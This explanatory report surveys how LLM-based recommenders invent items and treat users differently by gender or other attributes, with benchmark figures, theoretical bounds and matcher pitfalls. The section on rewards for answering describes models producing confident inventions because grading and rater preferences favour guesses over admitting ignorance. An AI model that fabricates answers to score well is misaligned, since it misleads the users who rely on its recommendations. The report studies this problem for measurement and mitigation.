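# Hallucination and Demographic Bias in Recommendations Made by Large Language Models

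## How a language model makes a recommendation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People ask chatbots which film to watch, which laptop to buy, what to study and where to invest. Companies use the models in shops and streaming services to generate suggestions or reorder existing ones. Researchers have found that models recommend things that do not exist and misdescribe real ones, which is called hallucination. They have also found that models make different recommendations to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race, age or religion for which unequal treatment is a concern.

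Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people seek such suggestions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information, a category much wider than recommendations. The shopping figures conflict. *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026), written for a retail trade association, reports that 49% of US holiday shoppers plan to use AI, ranging from 68% of Generation Z to 23% of baby boomers. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans had no such plan and only 14% meant to use AI for gift ideas. The gap may be partly due to differences in who was surveyed, and both surveys measured intentions, not purchases.

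### The conventional recommender

Suppose that someone who liked *Alien*, *Arrival* and *Moon* wants ten more films. A streaming service that uses no language model chooses from its catalog, the fixed set of items a recommender is allowed or able to offer, which here holds 5,000 films. The usual method, collaborative filtering, learns from records of who watched what. It assigns a row of numbers to each user and each film, and training adjusts these so that a user's numbers and a film's numbers combine into a high score when the user is likely to enjoy the film. The system then scores all 5,000 films, sorts them by score and returns the best ten. The ordered suggestions a system returns for one request are called a top-K list, where K is the number of suggestions, in this case 10.

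A traditional recommender cannot recommend a film outside its catalog, because it has no numbers from which to compute the film's score. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats hallucination as a problem that traditional systems do not have. But a catalog entry can still have a wrong description, or stay up after the service has lost the rights to the film. A fixed catalog also does not ensure equal treatment, since men and women may have different viewing histories and the scores depend on those histories.

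### Free generation

If the same person asks a chatbot that has no search tool, the model answers from its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, without consulting a catalog. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over possible next words. More exactly, the distribution is over tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts them further so that the model tends to produce answers that count as good responses to a request.

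To answer, the program feeds the request into the model, draws one token from the resulting distribution, adds that token to the text and repeats. The probability of a title that consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product:

P(title | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how likely one token is to follow the text before it, not whether the film exists. The three titles in the request raise the probability of other titles that people mention alongside them, so the method can produce a sensible list. But the title of a sequel to *Arrival* that nobody made is also a likely string of words. Deldjoo and colleagues give an example from travel, a "PalmSky Beach Resort" that is not in the database. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200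 studies, attributes such inventions to the fact that a language model, unlike a conventional recommender, is not limited to a predefined pool of items.

Free generation also has milder failures. The model may name a real film that the user's streaming service does not carry, or attach the wrong plot to a real title. It will also miss films released after its training text was collected, unless someone mentions them in the conversation.

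Information about the user, like the three films, is part of the text that comes before the first recommended title. A first name, the words "I am a woman", or a note the chatbot has stored from an earlier conversation can therefore shift every probability that follows. To test for this, researchers run a counterfactual audit, in which they repeat the same request while changing only the sensitive attribute and compare the lists. Because the program usually draws its tokens partly at random, even identical requests can return different lists. An auditor therefore has to repeat the unchanged request several times to learn how much the lists normally vary. If changing the attribute produces a larger difference than that, the audit has found a difference in the model's output, but showing that anybody is worse off for it requires other evidence.

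### Choosing from a list in the prompt

A company can use another program, often a conventional recommender, to pick perhaps fifty films from the catalog, so that the model doesn't have to name films itself. The system then puts their titles in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and instructs the model to return the best ten in order. The task is called reranking when the model only reorders what it was given.

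A model asked to rerank a list of real films can still include a title from outside the list, even an invented one, because it writes its answer token by token. Wang and colleagues conclude that candidate lists reduce such cases without eliminating them. A few lines of code can discard any title that is not among the fifty candidates, though the user may then get nine films instead of ten.

The list has to be short because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In the example, the earlier program removes 99% of the catalog before the language model does anything. If that program picks a different fifty films for men than for women, reranking can't restore the films it left out.

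A valid list can still treat users unequally. If the prompt contains exactly ten real films and the model must return all of them, every user gets the same ten. But the model may rank a science fiction film first for a man and ninth for a woman who made the same request, and users are more likely to act on what they see at the top. If the prompt contains fifty films, the model can vary which ten it returns as well as their order.

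The order of the candidates in the prompt also affects the recommendation. In a study from the survey by Wang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues showed that language models tend to favor items near the beginning of the candidate list. An auditor who shuffles the candidates between the "man" and "woman" versions of a request would therefore mix the effect of order with the effect of gender. In another study from the survey, Hou and colleagues shuffle the candidates several times for each request and combine the rankings, which reduces the influence of any single order.

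### Generation after a search

Chatbots can also search before they answer. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents or catalog records relevant to the request, and the system adds their text to the prompt before the model writes its answer. For the film request, the search might return recent reviews and a streaming service's current listings. The model could then suggest a film released last month, which it could not do from its weights alone.

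A commercial example is the shopping tool that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the user describes a need and answers questions about budget and preferences. The tool searches retail sites for prices, availability, reviews and specifications. As it searches, it shows products that the user can mark as "Not interested" or "More like this", and after a few minutes it returns a buyer's guide. OpenAI trained a small version of its GPT-5 model for this work. It warns that the tool may get details such as price and availability wrong, and advises users to check the merchant's site.

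Mistakes can occur at each step. The search may return an outdated page, the page may be false, or the model may misreport a correct page. The model may also add a title from its weights that none of the pages mentions. Deldjoo and colleagues describe cascading errors, in which a bad early retrieval can irreparably damage the final answer. Compared with free generation, searching should produce fewer nonexistent films, and a larger share of the errors should concern real ones, such as listing a film on a service that dropped it a month ago.

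Personal information can also affect recommendations through search. If the model writes the search queries, it may write different ones for different users and so retrieve different pages. It may also choose differently among the same pages. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT has a record that the user is into gaming and takes this into account when it looks for a laptop. This is useful to the user, but interests like gaming correlate to some degree with gender and age, so an auditor of such a tool has to control what its memory holds as well as what the request contains.

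### Training on item identifiers

Engineers can also train the model to output catalog codes instead of titles. Wang and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A program converts each item's description into a long row of numbers, so that similar items get similar numbers. A further step compresses each row into a short, fixed-length sequence of codes called a semantic ID. *Alien* might become 17-203-5, and a film much like it 17-203-88. The engineers then fine-tune (further train) a language model on users' histories written in these codes. The model now receives the history of the person in the example as three code sequences. It generates ten more, and a lookup table turns them back into films.

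A model that recommends items by code can still invent one. Three positions with 256 possible values each allow 256³ sequences, or about 16.8 million, so with a catalog of 5,000 films, more than 99.9% of the sequences match no film. Training makes the valid sequences far more probable, and Wang and colleagues find that semantic IDs substantially reduce hallucination compared with plain text. To rule out invented items, engineers can store all valid sequences as a branching tree and let the model choose, at each position, only among codes that continue a valid sequence. The system then has the same protection as a conventional recommender, but the catalog may still be out of date, and anything the model writes about a film can still be wrong.

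Demographic differences are harder to detect when the input is a viewing history that does not mention gender. If the women in the training records watched less science fiction, the model will recommend less of it to users with similar histories. An auditor cannot test for this by swapping "man" for "woman" in the input. The auditor can instead compare the recommendations given to real men and women, but their histories also reflect different tastes, so the cause of any difference is much less clear.

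Real services mix these arrangements. Some use the language model only to read item descriptions and pass the results to a conventional recommender, which draws up the list. Wang and colleagues name ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon among the companies that have used language models for recommendation. A customer usually cannot tell from the screen which arrangement produced a list. The rate at which a chatbot with no catalog invents films poorly predicts how often a shop's assistant will invent items.

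### Fairness to whom

In research on recommenders, "fairness" can refer to the treatment of users or of the people who make or sell the items. Wang and colleagues define user-side unfairness as a disparity in how a recommender treats users with different demographic attributes. Their example is a model that tends to recommend romance films to users who give their gender as female, and action or science fiction films to those who give it as male. Item-side unfairness is a bias toward items of certain categories, which disadvantages the people who make or sell other items. In news recommendation, for instance, Li and colleagues found that language models strongly favor popular providers.

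A recommender system can be fair to users but unfair to films or their makers, or the reverse. If every user receives the same ten studio blockbusters, men and women get equal treatment, but independent filmmakers get no exposure. Romance and science fiction films could also get equal exposure, each making up half of all recommendations, while the romance goes only to women and the science fiction only to men. This report covers fairness to users.

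Advising a user also differs from making a decision about someone else. When an employer has a model rank job applicants' resumes, the employer is the user, but bias may harm the applicants. When a job seeker asks a chatbot which careers to consider, the user is the one affected by the answer. Fairness toward the user is called first-person fairness. Evidence from resume screening does not settle whether a model's advice is fair, because a model could rank resumes fairly and still steer women who ask about careers toward lower-paid work, or it could give fair advice and rank resumes unfairly.

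The standard of comparison also differs, because two resumes that are identical except for the name should get the same rank, while two people who ask for advice may rightly get different answers. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish requests for information from requests for tailored advice, which helps show when answers should differ. The Boston Marathon's qualifying times by age and gender should be the same whoever asks, but a training plan should fit the runner's goals and fitness. A film recommendation contains both kinds of content. The choice of film may vary with the user, but whether the film exists and who directed it should not.

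## What counts as an invented recommendation, and why models produce them

A recommendation can misstate facts about an item in several ways, and "hallucination" fits some better than others. Suppose a runner asks a chatbot for waterproof trail shoes under $100. Here are five bad answers.

| The chatbot recommends | What is wrong | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| A shoe that no company has ever made | The item does not exist | Yes |
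| A real shoe that the shop running the chatbot does not sell | The item is outside the catalog | No, though it is a failure for the shop |
| A real shoe, described as waterproof, that leaks | A feature is false | Yes, unless a source made the mistake |
| A shoe that its maker discontinued two years ago | The item is gone | No, the information is out of date |
| A website, found through search, that takes payment and ships nothing | The seller is fraudulent | No, the system failed to vet its sources |

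Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and mentions a common alternative definition, a statement that neither the training data nor the prompt supports. A shoe that nobody has made counts under both definitions, but they give different answers when a source is wrong. If the manufacturer's page calls a leaky shoe waterproof and the chatbot repeats this, the claim is a hallucination only under the first definition, because it is false but has support. The runner is misled whether the chatbot repeated the claim or invented it, but a developer would have to fix different things, so it is more useful to reserve the word for falsehoods that the model itself supplied.

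By that standard, a discontinued shoe is not a hallucination. The model learned about it from text that was true when it was written. The answer is still wrong because the runner can't buy the shoe, but newer data would correct it. The fraudulent website is also real, and the chatbot may report its prices accurately. If the chatbot adds that the seller is reputable, and that claim didn't appear on any page, the claim is a hallucination.

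The most disputed case is a real shoe that isn't in the catalog. Deldjoo and colleagues put hallucinated and out-of-catalog items under one heading, and Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, counts every title outside the catalog as a hallucination. This makes some sense for a shop, since recommending a shoe implies that the shop sells it. A recommendation from a general chatbot doesn't imply that the chatbot sells the shoe, so the same answer is correct there.

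The cause is different too. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* that a pretrained model has no information about which items a particular company allows it to recommend. Training can supply that information. After they fine-tuned a model on item codes, 99% of the codes it generated belonged to real items. A copy that started from random weights reached the same figure, so a model can learn what is in a catalog without first reading about the products.

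### How RecRM-Bench divides the errors

Companies that check their own assistants classify errors differently. *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the factual errors in responses from Meituan, a Chinese platform for restaurants, hotels and other local services, into two types. An item hallucination is a made-up merchant or product, or a real one with details that conflict with the merchant's information. A content hallucination is a false or unsupported claim in the text around the items, such as misleading background information.

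Of 9,391 responses, 3,066 contained item hallucinations, 1,188 contained content hallucinations and 6,165 contained neither. These counts add up to more than the total because about 1,030 responses had both types. Only 160 had a content error alone, so bad general advice rarely appeared without a bad item. The researchers assembled the collection to train an automatic checker, so the shares may differ from what Meituan's users encounter.

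People first annotated 2,000 examples. The researchers turned the patterns in these examples into instructions for a language model, which labeled the responses. Under these instructions, the model looks up each recommended item's identifier in the results that the assistant's search tools returned. If the identifier is missing, the item counts as a hallucination. If it is there, the model compares the item's name, address, distance, rating, price and other details with the search results, and reports only errors serious enough to affect the user's decision.

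This procedure gives the same label to an invented restaurant and a real restaurant with the wrong price, so the figure of 3,066 doesn't show how many items were invented. It would also accept a closed or fraudulent shop if the search tool had listed it. Checking is also difficult. Zeng and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the mistakes leading models made as checkers were false alarms.

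### Hard cases

Ravikumar counts a recommended title as in the catalog if it refers to the same real-world item as some entry. A model that recommends *Se7en* from a catalog containing *Seven* has made no error, because both titles refer to the same film. Exact text matching is a poor substitute for this rule. Even after accents and similar variations were standardized, it found only about half of the items that a human annotator had confirmed.

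Near-duplicate products are harder to classify. If a company sells a jigsaw puzzle in 500-piece and 1,000-piece versions and a model recommends a 750-piece version, the model has either invented a product or given the wrong number of pieces for a real one. One workable test is whether a buyer would accept the nearest real version as the thing the model recommended. Many people would accept the 500-piece puzzle. But a printer cartridge whose number is off by one digit may not fit the printer, so it is better to count that cartridge as nonexistent. However, two careful people can apply this test to the same list and get different counts. The language model that Ravikumar used to match titles to catalog entries made errors mainly on numbered and sized variants like these.

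Whether a recommendation counts as invented also depends on when the chatbot makes it. If a chatbot invents a hotel in March and someone opens a hotel with that name in June, the March answer was still a hallucination, because the user could not have stayed there. The same answer in July names a real hotel, although details such as a pool or sea view may still be invented. Someone could also register an invented shop's name to defraud the customers whom chatbots send to it, and a search would then find that seller.

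The problem also affects tests of hallucination. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, and treated a name as nonexistent if it never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Even a search of that size can't prove that something doesn't exist, since a café that opened last week may not appear in any of the documents. The made-up names might also eventually turn up in training data, so the researchers built a procedure for generating new ones.

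A model could also make up a café name that happens to belong to a real café. This is a hallucination if the term means a statement without support, but not if it means a falsehood. The user gets a real café, but the answer is no evidence that the model's next suggestion will exist.

### Famous items and obscure ones

In free generation, the model builds a title token by token, so the result depends on how often that title appeared in the training text. If it appeared thousands of times, each correct token is very probable and the model reproduces the title. If it appeared once or never, the most probable tokens are those that fit the general pattern of such titles.

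*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example. Asked for papers on a marketing technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The paper does not exist, but the journal is real, as are authors called Chitturi and Raghunathan and another paper with "RFM and CLV" in its title. The model had apparently merged several real records into a false one.

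Niimi then had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100. Nineteen did not exist. Among the other 81, the more citations a paper had, the more closely the model's record matched the true one (a correlation of 0.75). Above about 1,000 citations, the match was almost word for word. Niimi could not observe how often a paper appears in the training text, so used citations as a proxy. When a record was partly wrong, the title, year and first author tended to be right. For one well-known paper, the model gave the correct first author but added four co-authors who had not worked on it.

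Niimi also reports that highly cited papers scored better for accuracy across all 100 records, but that comparison is weaker because a paper that does not exist has no citations, so the invented ones presumably fell into the low-citation group automatically. The study covers one model and one academic field. Its prompt required a list with no explanation, which left little room for an answer such as "I don't know".

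A model can also get a title wrong even if that title appeared often in its training data. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 on about 20 million browsing sessions from a Japanese news service. Given the headline a reader had just viewed, the model generated the next headline to recommend. It reproduced frequent headlines more closely than rare ones, but the correlations were only about 0.3.

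The model generated one popular headline for 25,840 of 193,815 prompts, always with a correct opening and a garbled ending. The headline was about whether our decisions are really our own, since the brain reacts before we choose. A reader could probably still find the article, so this is closer to a misdescribed item than an invented one. Random sampling did not cause the error, because Ishihara had the program take the most probable token at every step.

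Models also differ in how much they memorize. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorization rates for MovieLens-1M, a public film dataset, of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for Llama-3.1 405B, both now old models. Ravikumar suspects that memorization also explains why models rarely recommended films outside the catalog but recommended toys outside it about half the time. Film titles appear all over the web, while most toy names appear only on shopping pages. However, the toy figure includes real toys that the catalog lacks, so it only partly supports this explanation.

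Models can be more likely to invent an answer when the question presumes that one exists. Jung and Gonen asked six models about the names they had made up. The models wrongly went along with a name 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant, which presumes that it means something. A request for the best waterproof trail shoe under $100 likewise presumes that there is one, so it may also encourage invention, though the researchers did not test recommendations.

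### Why accurate training text is not enough

It would be natural to blame false statements in the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that these add errors, but they prove that a model would produce falsehoods even without them. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The test set is half valid statements and half plausible errors chosen at random. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

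error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total probability the training text gives them. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions.

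For recommendations, V/E should be small, since there are far more imaginable shoe names than real shoes. The important factor is therefore how well the model's probabilities separate real names from invented ones. This may be easy for famous shoes, but for obscure ones there may be nothing to learn, because no rule determines which plausible combinations of brand, word and number a company has sold.

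Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. It depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Following a method of Alan Turing's, this share estimates how likely the next question is to concern something that the training text never covered. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text are the only ones about that person, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing. A model that imitates text full of dates will supply a date anyway, and it will almost always be wrong. With probability of at least 99%,

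error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays E is 364. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 19%. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination varied with the novelty of the training data as the theory predicts.

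The birthday bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer and one way of writing it, that the answers are random and independent, and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. It also applies to a base model, meaning one without post-training. The price or street address of a little-known shop fits these assumptions fairly well. But a request for ten good films has many correct answers, so the singleton rate does not predict how many invented films a chatbot will recommend.

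Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the requirement of calibration. They show that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, and that more data alone can't eliminate the problem while the model still produces such statements. They too assume error-free training text, and they consider a model that receives no prompt. They also assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true. The last assumption is strong, because some unseen statements follow from what the model has learned.

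A recommender can partly avoid this result by naming only items it has seen. It would then never suggest anything new, and its descriptions might still contain new and false claims. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that not every language model must hallucinate, because a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" would not.

### Rewards for answering

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer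 loses nine points, for example, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Human preferences also encourage invention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. If a user asks for ten recommendations, a list of ten titles may look better than a list of six with an apology.

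This argument about incentives explains why invention might survive post-training, but it does not establish how much of the invention in recommendations those incentives cause. Post-training has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions. Still, models can invent answers even when explicitly invited to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and received three different wrong dates in three attempts. A search tool does not remove the incentive either. If the search finds no waterproof trail shoe under $100, a test that grades answers only as right or wrong still rewards the model for naming one.

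## Measuring whether recommended items exist and are described correctly

Researchers usually measure invented recommendations by looking up each suggestion in a catalog. The out-of-catalog rate, or OOD@K (for "out of domain"), is the share of suggestions that match no item there:

OOD@K = (suggestions that match no catalog item) ÷ (all suggestions)

If a chatbot recommends ten toys and three of them match nothing in a shop's catalog, OOD@10 for that list is 30%. The published figure averages over many users, so it can hide differences between groups.

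In May 2026 Ravikumar measured OOD@10 for four models on three catalogs: 62,423 films from MovieLens, 150,346 local businesses from Yelp, and 890,874 toys and games from Amazon. For each catalog, Ravikumar chose 300 users with at least 30 recorded interactions, put each user's 30 most recent interactions in a prompt, and asked for ten suggestions. The models had no search results and were not restricted to catalog titles. Excluding unusable answers, each model-catalog pair covered 295 to 300 users and just under 3,000 suggestions.

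| Model | Films | Local businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Every model did best on films and worst on toys. GPT-OSS is larger than Llama but had the highest hallucination rate on all three catalogs, so size did not help. Ravikumar is cautious about ranking the models because the title lookup makes mistakes, and it may make more of them on one model's suggestions than on another's.

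### How the matcher changes the rate

A matcher is the rule or model that decides whether a generated title refers to a given catalog item. To test matchers, Ravikumar labeled 201 suggestions by hand. For each suggestion, a search program retrieved eight similar catalog entries, and Ravikumar marked which one, if any, was the same item. Of the 78 toys in the sample, 37 were in the catalog.

The most common matcher in this research is a fuzzy rule that compares two titles as sets of words and gives a perfect score whenever one set contains the other. If the catalog has an entry titled "Wooden Train", the rule will accept "Wooden Train Station with Working Lights", even if no such station exists. The rule accepted 59 of the 78 toys, of which 32 were in the catalog and 27 were not. It missed another 5 that were in the catalog, which therefore contained 37 of the toys. The rule's net bias, the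 share it accepted minus the true share, was (59 − 37)/78, or about 0.28.

Other matchers err in the opposite direction. A second fuzzy rule puts the words of each title in order and compares the complete strings, so a large difference in length lowers the score. This prevents the train station mistake, but the rule also rejects real toys that the model calls by a shorter name than the catalog does. Ravikumar also tried a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the same eight entries and had to choose the matching one or none. The number of toys that each method accepted follows from its net bias:

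| Method | Toys accepted, out of 78 | OOD rate it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 37 | 53% |
| Exact match, after standardizing accents | 4 | 95% |
| Fuzzy rule, complete strings | 8 | 90% |
| Fuzzy rule, sets of words | 59 | 24% |
| Language model | 36 | 54% |

In practice, researchers run the word-set rule on the entire catalog of 890,874 entries rather than on eight. The catalog nearly always contains a short entry whose words all occur in the generated title, so the rule accepts 93.8% of the toys. An auditor could therefore report an OOD rate of 6% or 95% for the same suggestions, depending on the matcher.

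The usual way of choosing a matcher does not reveal this. It relies on a score called F1, which combines precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, with recall, the share of true matches that the matcher finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Of the 201 suggestions, 129 were in a catalog. A rule that accepts every suggestion has a precision of 129/201 = 0.64 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.78. This is higher than the 0.76 of the fuzzy rule that compares whole strings, even though accepting everything would give every model a hallucination rate of zero. Ravikumar chose the language model because its net bias was small on every catalog, at most 0.075 in either direction.

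Individual verdicts can be unreliable even when the bias is small. The language model accepted 36 toys and the person accepted 37, but 8 of the model's 36 were wrong and it missed 9 that it should have accepted. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but a shop that used the model to delete invented toys from a list would get the wrong verdict on 17 toys in 78.

If a matcher makes errors at a steady rate, a formula from medical screening can correct for them:

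true share in catalog = (accepted share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real catalog items that the matcher accepts, here 28/37, and specificity is the share of items outside the catalog that it rejects, here 33/41. The matcher accepted 50.7% of Mistral's toys, so the corrected share of real catalog items is (0.507 + 0.805 − 1) ÷ (0.757 + 0.805 − 1), or about 0.555. The correction lowers Mistral's OOD rate from 49% to about 44% and raises GPT-OSS's from 61% to 65%. The correction fails for films. The sample contained only three films from outside the catalog, too few to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

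The human labels also have weaknesses. In an earlier round, the person saw only entries that the matcher under test had picked, so they could not find any real match it had missed. This made the matcher's recall appear perfect, and Ravikumar discarded those labels. In the final round, only one person did the labeling, on a form that displayed the language model's verdict. The matcher was also one of the four models under test, though its bias was almost the same on its own suggestions as on the other models' suggestions.

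The overall OOD rate, anchored to the human labels, is 51.1% for toys (interval 41.5% to 60.7%), 11.0% for local businesses (8.4% to 17.0%) and 1.2% for films (0.6% to 7.2%). These intervals do not overlap, so the order of the three catalogs is much more certain than any single rate.

### Whether a model's confidence reveals its errors

Invented items would be less of a problem if models marked them as doubtful. Ravikumar also asked each model to rate its confidence in its suggestions from 0 to 100. A model is well calibrated if its ratings match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the suggestions it rates at 80 are in the catalog. The calibration in the proof by Kalai and colleagues concerns the probabilities from which a model generates text rather than its stated confidence.

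The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An auditor sorts the suggestions into bins by confidence, for example 70 to 80 and 80 to 90, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of suggestions that are correct:

ECE = Σ (suggestions in bin ÷ all suggestions) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

A low expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect, does not mean that a model rarely invents items. Among users whose next choice was a popular item, Mistral's ECE was 0.066 on local businesses, while Llama's was 0.196 on films because Llama was underconfident. Yet about one in nine of the businesses Mistral recommended was not in Yelp's catalog, while Llama almost never recommended a film outside the film catalog.

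The four models' confidence ratings varied little between catalogs. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across all twelve pairings of model and catalog, while the share of suggestions in the catalog ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. Claude averaged about 73 and Mistral about 85. As a result, all four were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, where their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 24 to 43 points. The ratings also did not change with obscurity within a catalog. Ravikumar compared users whose next toy was popular with users whose next toy was not. The share of Mistral's suggestions in the catalog was 52.1% for the first group and 28.2% for the second, but its average confidence was nearly the same.

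The measure may overstate overconfidence about toys, because a model that is confident a real toy exists is marked wrong if Amazon's data lacks the toy.

Ravikumar then tested whether a company could use the ratings to filter out bad suggestions. The procedure uses a separate group of 100 users to find the confidence threshold that would keep, say, 90% of the suggestions in the catalog. It then discards every suggestion below that threshold. If invented items tended to get low ratings, this would remove many of them and few real ones.

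Filtering out low-confidence suggestions barely reduced the hallucination rate. Across 48 settings, the largest reduction was 1.65 percentage points and the median was 0.02. In 18 settings, the rate rose slightly. For Mistral on toys, the strictest filter raised it from 49.3% to 50.0%. Better calibration alone would not solve this. Subtracting 35 points from every rating would bring a model's average confidence about toys closer to the truth but leave the suggestions in the same order, so the filter would discard the same ones.

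Ravikumar's explanation is that a model asked how confident it is in a recommendation rates how well the item suits the user, which has little to do with whether the item exists. Two further tests on Yelp, with a prompt that mentioned the catalog, give this some support. Llama's average confidence rose from 75 to 86 and Claude's fell from 67 to 53, although both models named more businesses that were in the catalog. The ratings depend on the wording, but the new prompt also changed the recommendations, so the tests do not isolate the wording's effect on confidence. The study leaves open whether another signal, such as the probabilities of the tokens in a title, would separate real items from invented ones.

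### Why some published rates are near zero

Other studies report hallucination rates hundreds of times lower. In *SRBench*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on films, beauty products and the same number of Yelp businesses as Ravikumar. When the prompt contained the user's full history, GPT-4.1's rates were 0.02% for films, 0.07% for beauty products and 0.15% for Yelp businesses. Seven of the eight models had rates of 0.1% or lower for films.

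The prompt listed the items in the user's history with their descriptions and catalog numbers, and asked the models for the numbers, rather than the names, of the items the user was most likely to choose next. It specified that each number must be an integer between 1 and the size of the catalog. Li and colleagues counted a suggestion as hallucinated only if the catalog contained no item with that number, so a program that picked numbers at random from the permitted range would almost never hallucinate by this measure.

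Some of the models did only slightly better than random guessing. The film catalog has 1,682 items, so five random numbers include the film that the user watched next about 0.3% of the time. Llama 2's recommendations included it 0.37% of the time. Its hallucination rate was 0.02%, so its numbers nearly always belonged to real films, but there is little sign that it could match those numbers to the films. The prompt identified only the films in the user's history.

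High rates also mean different things in this test and in Ravikumar's. Claude Sonnet 4 gave invalid numbers for 17.52% of its Yelp suggestions when it received a user's full history of up to 100 businesses, and for 0.06% when it received only the five most recent. Since the full history only added information about local businesses, the longer prompt probably made the model worse at following the instruction about the range. Ravikumar's 14.4% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Yelp instead counts names that match no business.

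### Software packages

It is easiest to check whether a recommended item exists when there is an official list of such items. Programmers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code also recommends packages, and researchers can check whether each name is in the registry at a given time.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

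Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the smallest share of the packages it mentioned, 3.63% of mentions, and GPT-5.4-mini the largest, 5.02%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. DeepSeek's weights are public and its rate was 4.80%, so the wide gap between commercial and open models has closed at this level. But the best model of 2026 did no better than the best of 2024. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, in which case their rates on new prompts could be higher.

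The ranking depends on the rate's denominator. When the rate is the share of answers with at least one invented package, it ranges from 2.15% to 3.39%, and GPT-5.4-mini moves from worst to best. That model declined to answer or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Questions written by a language model led to more invented packages than questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help.

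Even checking whether a package exists requires care. Earlier versions of Churilov's study compared names with a saved list of packages from 2025. For the November 2026 version, he queried the live registries, using two methods for each, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared the date each package first appeared with the date of the model's answer, so that a name somebody registered later still counted as invented. These changes lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. The largest correction was for Python packages whose registry name differs from the name programmers use in code. The models had correctly given the name used in code, but the earlier versions counted it as invented.

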